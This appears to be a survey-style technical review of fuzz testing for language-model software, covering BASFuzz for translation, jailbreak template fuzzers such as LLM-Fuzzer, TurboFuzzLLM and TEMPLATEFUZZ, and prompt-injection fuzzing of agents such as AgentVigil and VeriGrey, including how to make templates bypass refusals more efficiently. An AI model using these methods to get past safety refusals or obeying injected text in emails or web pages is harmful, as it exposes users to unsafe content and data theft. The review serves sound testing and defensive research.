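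BASFuzz then carries its best variant so far into the next round (a practice known as elitism) with probability 0.9 + 0.1p*, where p* is e^(−BLEU) for that variant divided by the sum of e^(−BLEU) over all the variants. It fills the other places by drawing from the remaining variants with similar weights. The loop ends when a variant brings BLEU below 0.2 or when no words are left.

### One round in numbers

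This example uses invented figures. The original input produces a translation with a BLEU score of 0.60, and the top-ranked word has four substitutes instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short.

| Variant | BLEU | Chance of passing the annealing rule | Chance of getting the second place in the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | (already in the beam) |
| B | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
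| D | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

None of the variants scores below 0.2, so the search continues. The probability that all four pass the annealing rule is 0.95 × 0.82, or 0.78, and this example assumes that they do. The entropy of their shares is 1.36, so the width formula gives 2 × (1 + 1.36/6) = 2.45. The paper doesn't explain how to round this, so the example uses 2.

Variant A damages the translation most. Its p* is 0.30, so BASFuzz keeps it with probability 0.93. If A is kept, one place remains, and the last column of the table shows each variant's chance of getting it. D improves the translation considerably, yet its chance is not much lower than B's. The weights are nearly equal because BLEU ranges only from 0 to 1, which limits the ratio between any two weights to e, about 2.7.

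In the next round, BASFuzz applies the substitutes for the second-ranked word to both texts in the beam. With its actual setting of ten substitutes per word, the first round takes 10 queries and the second takes 20.

According to its formulas, BASFuzz nearly always keeps its best text and chooses the rest of the beam almost at random. That could be a good strategy, but annealing's gradual cooling has little effect on which texts are kept. The released code may scale the scores differently, which would make the selection stricter.

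### How well it worked

Xiao and colleagues took their sentences from WMT16, a standard collection of translated texts from a 2016 competition. They tested three language pairs on five open models, ranging from Mistral with 7 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. That makes 15 settings, with 1,000 randomly chosen texts in each and six repeats. They compared BASFuzz with six other methods. The means over all 15 settings are:

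| Method | Inputs for which it found a failure | Words changed in the failing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 77.7% | 3.7% |
| MORPHEUS | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| ABFS | 58.7% | 6.9% |
| VFA | 58.5% | 4.7% |
| Seq2Sick | 49.6% | 5.1% |
| GreedyFuzz | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The abstract gives BASFuzz's effectiveness as 90.335 per cent. That is its best single result, for German on Llama 3, and not the mean.

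BASFuzz had the highest success rate in every setting, but the margin varied a lot. For Russian on Mistral, it beat MORPHEUS by 70.525 to 70.513 per cent, a difference of less than one text across all six repeats. For German on InternLM, a 20-billion-parameter model, it led the next-best method by more than 12 percentage points. Larger models did not always fail less often. BASFuzz found failures for 86 per cent of inputs on Llama 3, the largest model, compared with 69 per cent on the much smaller Phi-4.

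The denominator of the success rates isn't entirely clear. Averages over six runs of 1,000 texts should be multiples of 1/6,000, but several of the published rates aren't (88.611 per cent, for example). The researchers probably left out some texts, perhaps those whose translations already scored below 0.2, but they don't mention it. Even if such texts did count as successes, there can't have been many, because GreedyFuzz would have succeeded on them too and its success rate never exceeded 9 per cent.

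The small number of changed words is the more striking result, and it deserves some suspicion. A rate of 3.7 per cent is one word in 27, which is roughly the length of the instruction plus a medium-length sentence, so the average failing input differs from its seed by perhaps one or two words. Mistranslating one word usually leaves most of the BLEU score intact, as the "must" example shows, so changing one word of the sentence shouldn't often push the score below 0.2 unless it started close to that. Changing the instruction easily could. Xiao and colleagues don't report the starting scores or how many of the changes were in the instruction, both of which would help a great deal in interpreting the success rate.

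Counting changed words is also a crude way to compare methods. MORPHEUS changes only the inflections of words, such as changing "scheduled" to "schedule", so giving 17 per cent of words the wrong ending may alter the meaning less than one badly chosen synonym. Tan and colleagues showed crowd workers a sample of the English inputs it produced, and the workers rated more than nine in ten as at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the originals.

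The grammar figures are hard to believe. According to an automatic checker, BASFuzz's failing inputs averaged 12.5 grammatical errors, the fewest of any method. One or two substitutions can't produce a dozen errors. The inputs mix an English instruction with a sentence in another language, so the checker may have flagged words in whichever language it wasn't set up to check. An error count for the unmutated seeds would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

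### What the weaker methods show

GreedyFuzz is the most instructive baseline because it also has a feedback loop. Xiao and colleagues designed it for comparison, as standard fuzz testing with a greedy search. It found failures for 2.3 to 8.6 per cent of inputs, depending on the setting. The way a loop searches clearly matters, and having one is not enough.

Greedy search alone isn't to blame, though, because MORPHEUS is also greedy and still came within about five points of BASFuzz without a beam or annealing. MORPHEUS goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in order, tries the other inflected forms of each, and keeps whichever does the most damage. If it reaches the end without causing a failure, it tries again in reverse order.

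A comparison on Phi-4 supports the same conclusion. Without annealing and the variable width, BASFuzz is a standard beam search, and it still succeeded on 55 to 64 per cent of inputs, while GreedyFuzz succeeded on 2 to 4 per cent. A greedy search is a beam search of width one, and keeping a few extra texts is unlikely to account for a gap of 50 to 60 points. GreedyFuzz probably differs in some other respect, such as the substitutes it uses or how soon it stops, but the paper describes it in a single sentence, so there is no way to tell.

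Results for greedy methods elsewhere vary just as widely. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 0.4 to 15.2 per cent for greedy and gradient-based methods on a set of news articles, using models much smaller than today's. But in the classification tests for BASFuzz, two older greedy methods, TextFooler and PWWS, averaged 68 and 66 per cent. Greedy methods differ so much in design that knowing a tool is greedy is not enough to predict how well it will do.

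A better test would change only the search. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) compares a prompt optimiser's beam search with a greedy search and with a single round of candidates, keeping the number of model calls the same. Beam search did best on every task. This is reasonable evidence that a beam helps, although the models are old and the size of the benefit may not carry over to fuzzing.

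Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback directly, by comparing MORPHEUS with a version that picked inflections at random. On an older translation model, random changes lowered the average BLEU score from 40.8 to 27.7 on a 0-to-100 scale, and guided changes lowered it to 17.3. Guidance clearly helped, but random changes alone caused more than half as large a drop.

The version of MORPHEUS in the BASFuzz experiments may not be very close to the original. Tan and colleagues designed the original for English, where a word usually has fewer than five inflections. An input with 15 eligible words would need fewer than 150 queries, even with the second pass. In the BASFuzz experiments, MORPHEUS averaged more than 590 queries per failure found. Czech and Russian words have many more forms, which may explain part of the difference, but Xiao and colleagues don't describe how they adapted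 the tool.

Two other baselines, ABS and ABFS, come from the same research group and were among the closest rivals. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (2024) introduced ABS, an adaptive beam search. ABFS uses best-first search, which keeps promising texts in a queue and always expands the best one, even if it came from an earlier round. ABFS adds a new text to the queue only if it beats the best so far, so it never completes a combination of changes whose first step does no damage. The group built both tools for classification, which may be why they did worse on translation.

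### Which parts of BASFuzz matter

Xiao and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. They did this only on Phi-4. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Version | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard beam search | 54.7 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Beam search with the variable width | 56.7 | 65.7 | 63.3 |
| Beam search with annealing | 57.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
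| Complete search, but substitutes from ordinary WordNet | 52.0 | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| Complete BASFuzz | 64.6 | 72.7 | 69.9 |

The complete search gains 8 to 10 points over standard beam search. Annealing alone contributes 3 to 5 points and the variable width 1 to 2, so the complete search gains more than the sum of the two. Elitism, which has no separate result, may explain the difference. Judging by the formulas, it selects more strongly than any other step, so it is the one most worth testing separately. The variable width saved only 0.5 to 4 per cent of queries compared with standard beam search, as expected from a formula that can't narrow the beam.

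The choice of substitutes matters about as much as the search. Replacing BASFuzz's substitutes with those from ordinary WordNet lowered the success rate by 8 to 13 points. Ranking candidates with the embedding model, rather than using the multilingual WordNet alone, raised the success rate by 2 to 6 points and cut the number of queries by 13 to 44 per cent.

The WordNet row adds to the doubts about the instruction. Xiao and colleagues describe traditional WordNet resources as limited to English. If the WordNet version used those resources, it could have changed little besides the English instruction, because the sentences were in Czech, German and Russian. It still found failures for more than half of the inputs in each language. Rerunning BASFuzz without changing the instruction would show how many of its failures come from changes to the sentences.

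### What a failing test costs

On Phi-4, BASFuzz needed an average of 149 queries per failure for Czech, 188 for Russian and 287 for German. The search uses most of these queries. For example, if an input has 25 words that BASFuzz may change and the beam width stays at 2, scoring the original and ranking the words takes 26 queries, the first round takes 10, and each later round takes 20. Finding a failure in the second round would therefore take 56 queries in total, while going through all 25 words without finding one would take 516.

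The averages are hard to use for planning because the paper doesn't make clear whether they include queries on inputs that never failed. With a success rate of about 70 per cent, those unsuccessful searches could easily account for most of the queries. A tester who wants to set a query budget would need the number of queries per seed, reported separately for successful and unsuccessful searches.

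BASFuzz was also faster than the closest competing methods. It took 2,164 seconds less per failure than MORPHEUS, which the paper reports as an 83 per cent reduction, or about 7 minutes instead of 43. It was only 160 seconds per failure faster than ABS. These times were measured on a server with A100 graphics processors and would differ for a tester who calls a commercial model over the internet.

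### Classification, and newer models

The same loop can test software that assigns labels if it uses a different score. Xiao and colleagues used the model's confidence in the original label as the feedback signal and counted a failure when the label changed. This requires slightly more access than testing translation, because the tester needs a confidence figure as well as the text of the answer. They tested the same five models on labelling sentiment in financial news, the topics of news articles, and opinions in film reviews.

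BASFuzz's success rate averaged 78.3 per cent. The paper compares this with 67.9 per cent for TextFooler, but the best rival was ABS, at 73.3 per cent, so the lead is again about five points. GreedyFuzz averaged 33 per cent, far better than on translation, and reached 74 per cent in one setting, so a loop that does very poorly on one task can evidently be useful on another.

The change rate is also odd here. BASFuzz changed an average of 1.1 per cent of words, or one in 92, although these datasets consist largely of single sentences and short snippets. Since every real success has to change at least one word, either the instruction was much longer than the text to classify, or some successes involved no change.

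All five models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the success rates don't show how often BASFuzz would break a translation assistant today. They also don't show whether newer models would be easier or harder to break. Phi-4, the newest of the five, was the hardest to break on translation but the easiest on classification, where BASFuzz succeeded on about 85 per cent of inputs. The nearest recent work is *STELLAR* (2026), which applies search-based testing to complete applications but doesn't replicate BASFuzz. One of its two case studies tests how public and proprietary models handle malicious and safety-critical questions, and the other tests an in-car assistant that looks up and recommends venues to the driver. In both, *STELLAR* found more categories of failure and substantially more failing inputs than existing methods.

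## What can be mutated, and how does the loop choose what to try next?

BASFuzz changes one word at a time and guides its search with a score that shifts slightly after almost every change. Other fuzzers change larger pieces of text, up to the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads, and many get only a success-or-failure result for each attempt. The text a fuzzer changes limits which failures it can find, and the amount of feedback it gets from unsuccessful attempts affects how many queries it needs.

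### Five levels of mutation

| Level | What the operator changes | What stays fixed | Failures it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and words | Letters or single words | The rest of the sentence and, ideally, its meaning | Unstable answers |
| Sentences | The wording and order of a whole sentence | Its meaning | Unstable answers |
| Prompt templates | The text around a request | The request | Unsafe answers |
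| Conversation format | The markers and standing text around the messages | The user's request | Unsafe or garbled answers |
| Documents and tool outputs | Material the software reads while working | The user's task | Prompt injection |

Character-level operators imitate typing errors, for example by swapping two letters. They rarely obscure the meaning, so a changed answer is fairly good evidence of instability. Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning. BASFuzz compares substitutes without considering the rest of the sentence. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding a word and using a small language model to suggest others that fit the gap. But a word can fit the gap and still change the meaning. For example, "must" fits almost anywhere that "may" does. This isn't a problem for *NeuronFuzz*, because it mutates only the text around a harmful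 request.

Paraphrasing a sentence allows changes that single substitutions can't make, such as replacing the whole phrase "in Fällen" with "unter Bedingungen", which BASFuzz's stop-word rule prevents. Each paraphrase usually requires a call to a helper model, and the freer the paraphrase, the harder it is to check that the meaning is unchanged. *STELLAR* changes the test input indirectly, by mutating a list of features that describe it.

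A prompt template is a reusable text with a gap for a request. In jailbreak testing, the template might set up a fictional scene, and the gap takes a request that the model should refuse. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mutates the template and keeps the request fixed, so one good template can serve for many requests. The template doesn't have to keep its meaning, which removes the hardest constraint on mutating words and sentences. In *GPTFUZZER*, the first paper on the same tool, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a filter could block every variant by looking for keywords in the unchanged request.

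Before a model receives a conversation, software joins the messages into one text and adds markers to show who wrote each part. The format it follows is called the chat template, and users don't normally see it. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates five elements of this text: the developer's standing instruction, the earlier messages, the speaker labels, the separators between messages, and the cue for the model to start answering. In tests on Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, mutating only one element produced unsafe answers to between 27 and 60 per cent of 520 harmful requests, depending on the element, with the most effective format found. The figure was 96 per cent when all five elements could be mutated.

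Changing the format can also spoil ordinary answers. An earlier method deletes the format, and Shen and colleagues found that this cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 30 per cent. Their feedback signal therefore combines the success rate with accuracy on ordinary questions, giving accuracy four times the weight. The accuracy figure may be more useful than the success rate to a developer who could ship the wrong format by mistake. The jailbreak figures matter most to companies that release open models, since anyone who can edit the format already controls far more than a customer of a translation assistant does. Shen and colleagues also imitated format changes inside an ordinary prompt, and they report success rates of 80 to 100 per cent with this method on five commercial models whose format users can't edit.

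At the last level, the fuzzer changes text that the user didn't write. For the translation assistant, this could be the other party's contract. For an agent, it could be an email, a product review or the result of a tool call.

### How template fuzzing works

LLM-Fuzzer starts with a pool of 77 jailbreak templates written by people. Each round has five steps:

1. The scheduler picks a template from the pool.
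2. A helper model applies a randomly chosen operator to it.
3. The fuzzer puts a harmful request in the gap and sends the result to the system under test.
4. A judge labels the response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if not.
5. If the label is 1, the new template joins the pool. If it is 0, the fuzzer discards it.

Yu and colleagues use a language model for the second step because AFL's random edits, which suit binary files, would turn most sentences into nonsense. They run it at a temperature of 1, so the same operator can produce many different variants of the same template. It has five operators:

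- **Rephrase** rewords each sentence and keeps the meaning.
- **Expand** adds new material at the beginning.
- **Shorten** condenses the template.
- **Crossover** combines two templates into one.
- **Generate** writes a new template in a similar style with different content.

The judge is a small classifier trained on 7,700 hand-labelled responses, and its labels matched human labels on about 96 per cent of a validation set.

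Unlike AFL, LLM-Fuzzer keeps only inputs that have already caused a failure, so it can't build on partial progress.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues took 46 requests that Llama 2 7B had refused with all 77 templates and allowed 500 queries per request. The tool found a working template for 43 of them when it started from the full pool, with an average of 178 queries, and for all 46 when it started from only the five most effective templates, with an average of 22.

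Feedback can't have contributed much to these results. The search for each request stopped at its first success, and until then every score was zero and no new template had joined the pool. If each request had a fresh run, as the description suggests, every successful template was one mutation away from a human-written one. The eightfold reduction in queries came from choosing better seeds. But to rank the 77 templates, Yu and colleagues had already run each on 100 requests. That took 7,700 queries, more than the 7,100 or so that the better seeds saved across the 46 requests.

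Testing each template on many requests gives the loop more information. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues ran every new template on 100 requests, used the share of unsafe answers as its score, and added it to the pool if it worked on at least one. The limit of 50,000 queries allowed 500 new templates. The best of them worked on 60 per cent of the requests, compared with 20 per cent for the best human-written template. When the loop used only one operator, the best template worked on 23 per cent (shorten) to 47 per cent (crossover) of the requests, depending on the operator, so using several operators helped.

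### What the later refinements save

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, kept this design and added to it. They added five operators. Two of them insert fixed text that discourages refusals, one adds new material at the end, and two have the helper model imitate changes that have already worked. They also added rules that learn which templates and operators to choose, an early stop for templates that seem useless, and a warm-up that tries the original templates first. Each tool had 4,000 queries to find unsafe answers from GPT-4o to 200 harmful requests:

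| Version | Requests with an unsafe answer | Queries per successful request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20.3 |
| Without the new selection rules | 76% | 26.1 |
| Without the new operators | 54% | 37.1 |
| Without the early stop and warm-up | 42% | 47.9 |
| Without the early stop only | 31% | 65.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73.3 |

The last two columns measure nearly the same thing. Goel and colleagues divide all the queries by the number of successful requests, and on GPT-4o both tools used roughly the whole budget. Dividing 4,000 queries by 56 successes gives 71 per success, and 196 successes gives 20. The saving is real, but it isn't evidence separate from the success rate. It also shrinks on weaker models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both tools succeeded on every request, the average fell only from 3.1 queries to 2.8.

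The early stop matters most because it lets the loop test more templates with the same number of queries. GPTFuzzer runs each new template on every request that is still unbroken, so 4,000 queries tested fewer than 30 templates. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template once it has failed on a random tenth of the requests. A useless template then uses 20 queries instead of 200, so 4,000 queries can test up to 200 templates. However, a template that works on one request in twenty has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of failing on all of the first 20 and being dropped. TurboFuzzLLM can return to such a template later through an operator that leaves it unchanged.

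Removing only the early stop hurt performance more than removing both the early stop and the warm-up, probably because a warm-up without the early stop uses much of the budget on original templates that don't work.

Shen and colleagues reran both tools on Llama 2 7B, with up to 100 queries for each of 50 requests. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 15 requests and TurboFuzzLLM on 33. The published averages, 39 queries for GPTFuzzer and 46 for TurboFuzzLLM, cover only the successful searches. If the unsuccessful searches count as 100 queries each, GPTFuzzer needed about 272 queries per success and TurboFuzzLLM about 98. That difference is close to the threefold reduction that Goel and colleagues claim.

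In another comparison, Shen and colleagues gave each tool 100 templates instead of a fixed number of queries, and ran the templates on all 520 requests. Across twelve open models, GPTFuzzer's best template averaged 69 per cent and TurboFuzzLLM's 68 per cent. Stopping early can't help in this test, so the result is consistent with the table above.

TEMPLATEFUZZ itself succeeded on 47 of the 50 requests, with an average of 13 queries. That average can't include its preliminary sampling, which takes 15,600 queries, as many as 30 rounds on the full set of 520 requests.

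### Choosing a seed as a bandit problem

A scheduler has to decide whether to keep mutating a template that has done well or try one it knows little about. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. One standard solution, UCB1, gives each option a score:

score = s/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the scheduler has tried the template, s is the number of those tries that succeeded, and N is the total number of trials across all templates. The first term is the template's success rate so far, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as n grows. The scheduler picks the template with the highest score.

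Suppose a pool has three templates and the fuzzer has made 50 trials:

| Template | Successes | Trials | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The scheduler tries template C next even though it has never worked, because two failures are only weak evidence against it. If C keeps failing, its score falls to 1.62, 1.41, 1.26 and then 1.15, so after four more failures the scheduler moves on to B.

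Yu and colleagues compared this kind of rule with three other ways of choosing a seed, using the same 100 requests and 50,000 queries as before. The figures are the share of requests on which the best template worked, and the share on which at least one of the best five did:

| Seed choice | Best template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| In rotation | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
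| Tree search | 60% | 87% |

The tree search is a custom version of Monte Carlo tree search. It records which template came from which, with the original seeds as the first branches. To choose a template, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score, calculated with a formula similar to UCB1, until it reaches a template with no descendants.

Yu and colleagues made two changes to keep the search from going deeper and deeper into one family of templates. At each step, the search has a 10 per cent chance of stopping early and using the current template. The reward also falls by 0.1 for each step along the path, but is at least 0.2 for any success. A template that works on 18 of 20 requests has a reward of 0.9 before this deduction and 0.5 at the end of a four-step path.

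The evidence that learning from past results helps looks solid here, but it is less certain that a tree helps. The five-point gap between UCB and tree search amounts to five requests out of 100. When Goel and colleagues replaced TurboFuzzLLM's simpler bandit rule with the tree search, the success rate fell from 98 to 72 per cent. Their budget was less than a tenth as large, and may have been too small for a tree to be useful. Their results are also noisy. Replacing the learned choice of operator with a random one lowered the success rate to 75 per cent, yet removing both selection rules gave 76 per cent, slightly better than removing either one alone.

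Random selection is also a stronger baseline than one might expect. The best format from Shen and colleagues' guided search worked on 96 per cent of requests, compared with 74 per cent for random selection with the same operators.

UCB1 is better seen as a sensible heuristic for template fuzzing than as an optimal policy, because its theoretical guarantee assumes a fixed set of options with steady payoffs. In template fuzzing, the pool of templates grows, and TurboFuzzLLM drops each request once it gets an unsafe answer, so the remaining requests get harder and a template's payoff tends to fall.

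### When almost every attempt fails

A scheduler needs some successes to learn from. If each query has a 0.001 chance of success, the expected wait for the first one is 1,000 queries, and a search limited to 500 would find none about 61 per cent of the time. Until the first success, every template has a success rate of zero, so UCB1 ranks them only by the exploration bonus and always picks the one it has tried least. This amounts to rotating through the pool, which produced the weakest single template in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

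Pass/fail scores can also hide large differences between templates. Suppose one template succeeds with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.01. After 20 trials of each, there is an 80 per cent chance that neither has succeeded, so both have the same score even though one is ten times better.

Newer models make this problem worse. Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Fuzzer on five open models released between July 2024 and April 2026, with 100 harmful requests. On three of them it found a working template for at least 93 per cent of requests, after 180 to 215 responses on average. On the other two, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded on only about half, and the average rose to 244 and 304 responses. These averages leave out unsuccessful searches, so the total number of responses per success was higher.

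One remedy is to run each template on a batch of requests, so that it earns a score such as 0.03 instead of 0 or 1. This works only if some requests in the batch succeed, and it multiplies the number of queries. A graded judge gets more out of a single response. Yu and colleagues sort responses into four kinds when they label them:

- a full refusal
- a response that plays along with the scenario but withholds the harmful content
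- a response that gives the content with warnings
- full compliance

Their judge then reduces these four grades to two, so the first two kinds both score zero. Keeping all four would let the fuzzer build on a template that had got the model to play along, but it could also collect templates that never get the model to do more than that. Shamsi and colleagues' danger score, described earlier, is a finer scale of the same sort and has the same weakness.

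For software that assigns labels, the loop can use the model's confidence as its signal, as BASFuzz does. If one variant lowers the confidence in the label "permission" from 0.95 to 0.90 and another lowers it to 0.60, the second is the better one to mutate next, although neither has changed the label. This signal takes less computation because no judge has to interpret the answer, but many commercial interfaces don't provide confidence scores, and a free-text answer has no single label to score.

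A tester with access to the weights can also use the model's internal activity as a continuous score, as Xu and colleagues do, without waiting for the model to write a response.

The wording of a refusal also contains information, and PAIR's helper model can respond to the reason given. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PAIR needed 16 to 22 responses per success on the models where LLM-Fuzzer needed 180 to 304. Its success rate was 5 to 16 points lower than LLM-Fuzzer's on three of the five models. Part of the gap in responses may come from PAIR giving up sooner, since abandoning hard requests early lowers the average for the ones it completes. Still, a gap of about tenfold suggests that reducing each response to 0 or 1 discards a lot of information.

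### Fuzzing what an agent reads

An agent is software in which a language model chooses and calls tools, such as a browser or an email account, to complete a task over several steps. Early fuzzers for prompt injection didn't need an agent. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) applies LLM-Fuzzer's cycle to a pool of injection prompts and sends each variant to the model as a user's prompt.

An attacker who targets someone else's agent usually can't write the user's prompt. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can change only outside material, such as a review on a shopping site or an event in a calendar. The user's harmless request stays fixed. The fuzzer's only feedback is whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues warn that such limited feedback can turn fuzzing into random search.

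The fuzzer starts with templates that already work some of the time, so the early rounds produce some successes. It uses UCB1 to choose seeds from a tree of past mutations. It also tests each template on a set of tasks and adds a bonus for tasks that no earlier template had broken. In an invented example with 20 tasks, one template works on six that earlier templates had already broken, and another works on four, including three new ones. If the score is the success rate plus the share of newly broken tasks, the first template gets 0.30 and the second 0.35. The fuzzer therefore prefers the second, although it works on fewer tasks.

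AgentVigil succeeded in 71 per cent of cases against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and in 70 per cent against GPT-4o on a benchmark for web agents. Both figures are nearly double the success rates of the benchmarks' own attacks. On tasks not used during fuzzing, it still succeeded in 65 and 59 per cent of cases, so most of the attacks it found weren't specific to the tasks used to find them. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. AgentVigil uses the same five operators as LLM-Fuzzer, and Wang and colleagues note that small models can run them.

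A developer can get richer feedback by recording what the agent does. *VeriGrey* (2026) logs the sequence of tool calls in every run and uses it much as a grey-box fuzzer uses code coverage. Suppose an injected sentence is meant to make the translation assistant email a contract to a stranger, and the assistant opens the email tool but sends nothing. A pass/fail check would record only a failure, but the log shows a call the assistant wouldn't normally make while translating, which is a good reason to mutate that sentence further. *VeriGrey* also has operators that fit the injection to the user's task. An outside attacker wouldn't have this log, so the method suits a company testing its own agent.

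A tester could also target tool descriptions, the short texts an agent reads to decide which tool to call. The tester could reword a description without changing what the tool does, or keep the description fixed and vary the user's requests, then check whether the agent still calls the right tool with the right details. This would reveal failures that occur without an attacker, such as an assistant overwriting the original contract because the description of "save" was vague.

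### Resetting and isolating the runs

An agent changes its environment as it works, so one run can affect the next. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a malicious email leads the agent to send private information to a particular address, and the tester checks that address's inbox to see whether the attack worked. If nobody empties the inbox between runs, a message from an earlier success may make the check pass even if the agent ignored the new injection. The old malicious email may also remain in the user's mailbox, where the agent reads it together with the new one. In both cases the fuzzer raises the wrong template's score and uses more queries on it.

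The tester therefore has to restore mailboxes, files, calendars and any memory the agent keeps to the same starting point before every run. Simultaneous runs need separate copies of all of these. This can make agent runs considerably slower than single queries to a model, which is another reason to want more than one bit of feedback from each run.

Runs also need isolation from the outside world, because a successful test makes the agent do something its user didn't want, and that action has real effects if the tools are real. Wang and colleagues got agents in a real-world environment to open arbitrary web addresses, including malicious sites and download links. GPT-Red's attack on OpenAI's vending-machine agent in 2026 is another example. The researchers chose the goals of these attacks in advance, but a fuzzer may run hundreds of variants that nobody has read, and an agent can respond to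 a garbled instruction in ways nobody planned.

The simplest protection is to replace the tools with simulated ones. *VeriGrey* does part of this by simulating the return of the injected text while the agent works on the user's task. But a simulated tool may not behave like the real one, and an agent that resists an injection in a simplified test page may still follow it in a full browser. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) therefore runs its fuzzer inside the agent's actual browser. A tester can combine the two approaches by using the real browser with test accounts on a closed network, so that the agent's clicks don't reach anyone else's systems.

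## How can a free-text answer be judged a failure?

A translation can be worded correctly in many ways, so a tester can't check it against a list of correct answers the way they can check a label. Mutation makes this harder, because a changed input may require a different answer. If the fuzzer replaces the German word for "lease" with the word for "contract", an assistant that still writes "lease" has made a mistake.

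Testers mainly use four kinds of oracle for free text:

| Oracle | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | Compare the English with a human translation | Rejects a correct translation that uses other words |
| Metamorphic relation | Reword the clause and compare the two translations | Accepts a mistake that appears in both |
| Model judge | Ask a second language model whether the English keeps the meaning | Flags so many good answers that real failures get lost among them |
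| Structured data | Compare the dates and sums in the English with a record of the contract | Misses errors in anything the record leaves out |

### Similarity to a reference

BASFuzz uses a BLEU score of 0.2 as its failure threshold for translations. It can replace a word in the source text with a broader or narrower term, such as "vehicle" with "car", but it doesn't change the reference translation to match. A faithful translation of the changed text therefore loses points where it differs from the reference.

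Changing one word lowers BLEU only slightly if the translation otherwise matches the reference. With the reference "the vehicle is in front of the house", changing "vehicle" to "car" lowers the score from 1 to 0.71. But an assistant that words things differently from the reference starts closer to the failure threshold of 0.2. If the reference is "the tenant may terminate the lease at any time", the correct translation "the renter can end the lease at any time" scores 0.47. Suppose the fuzzer then replaces "Mietvertrag" (lease) with the broader "Vertrag" (contract), and the assistant correctly writes "the renter can end the contract at any time". No four-word sequence matches the reference, so BLEU is zero and the oracle reports a failure. One common smoothing method would raise the score to about 0.29, which passes, so the verdict can depend on a setting in the BLEU software.

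The same oracle passes the mistranslation with "must", which scores 0.66, so it can accept a serious error as well as reject a correct translation. The search probably makes this worse. The longest match in this example runs through "lease", so BASFuzz would rank that word near the top and change it early.

A simple repair is to edit the reference along with the source. If the reference also contains "contract", the score returns to 0.47. Xiao and colleagues instead look for false alarms by counting grammatical errors. That wouldn't help here because "Vertrag" is grammatical.

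Some seeds may also score below 0.2 before any change because the assistant's wording differs from the reference. The published algorithm checks for success only after its first round of substitutions. Without a filter, it would usually count such a seed as a success with one word changed, even though the change did not cause the low score.

How a tester treats these seeds affects the success rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 seeds start below the threshold and the search breaks 600 of the other 900. The success rate is 70 per cent if the 100 count as failures found, 67 per cent if the tester drops them, and 60 per cent if they count as unsuccessful searches. The BASFuzz paper doesn't describe a rule for them. The cleanest choice is to drop them and report how many there were, since the tester can't show that a mutation broke an answer that had already failed.

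### Comparing answers with each other

Metamorphic testing does without a reference. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a response to the "oracle problem", where the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. The tester runs related inputs and checks whether their outputs are related as they should be. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as:

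Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the software, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For the contract clause, Rᵢ could be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ could be "the two translations mean the same thing". If Rᵢ holds and Rₒ doesn't, the oracle reports a failure.

In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), GPT-4o received a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and a question about which features glaciers form. The sentence doesn't answer the question, so the model correctly replied "unknown". When the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The tool could report a failure because the two answers differed, without knowing which was right.

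LLMORPH is a tool for running such tests. To build it, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks from 44 of them, and implemented 36 of the relations. Most of the 191 require equivalent outputs. The next most common type requires the outputs to differ, and it uses mutations that would invalidate an equivalence test. For example, replacing "may" with "must" in a source clause changes its meaning, so a tester can check whether the translation changes too.

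LLMORPH changes only the text the model works on, not the task instruction. This avoids one problem with BASFuzz, where rewording the instruction can change the task. For free text, LLMORPH converts the answers from before and after the change into embeddings and compares them. By default, answers with a similarity above 0.8 count as equivalent and those below 0.4 as different. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds on preliminary data to keep 75 per cent of the true failures, losing the rest in exchange for fewer false alarms. Two translations that differ only in "may" and "must" would probably be similar enough to pass.

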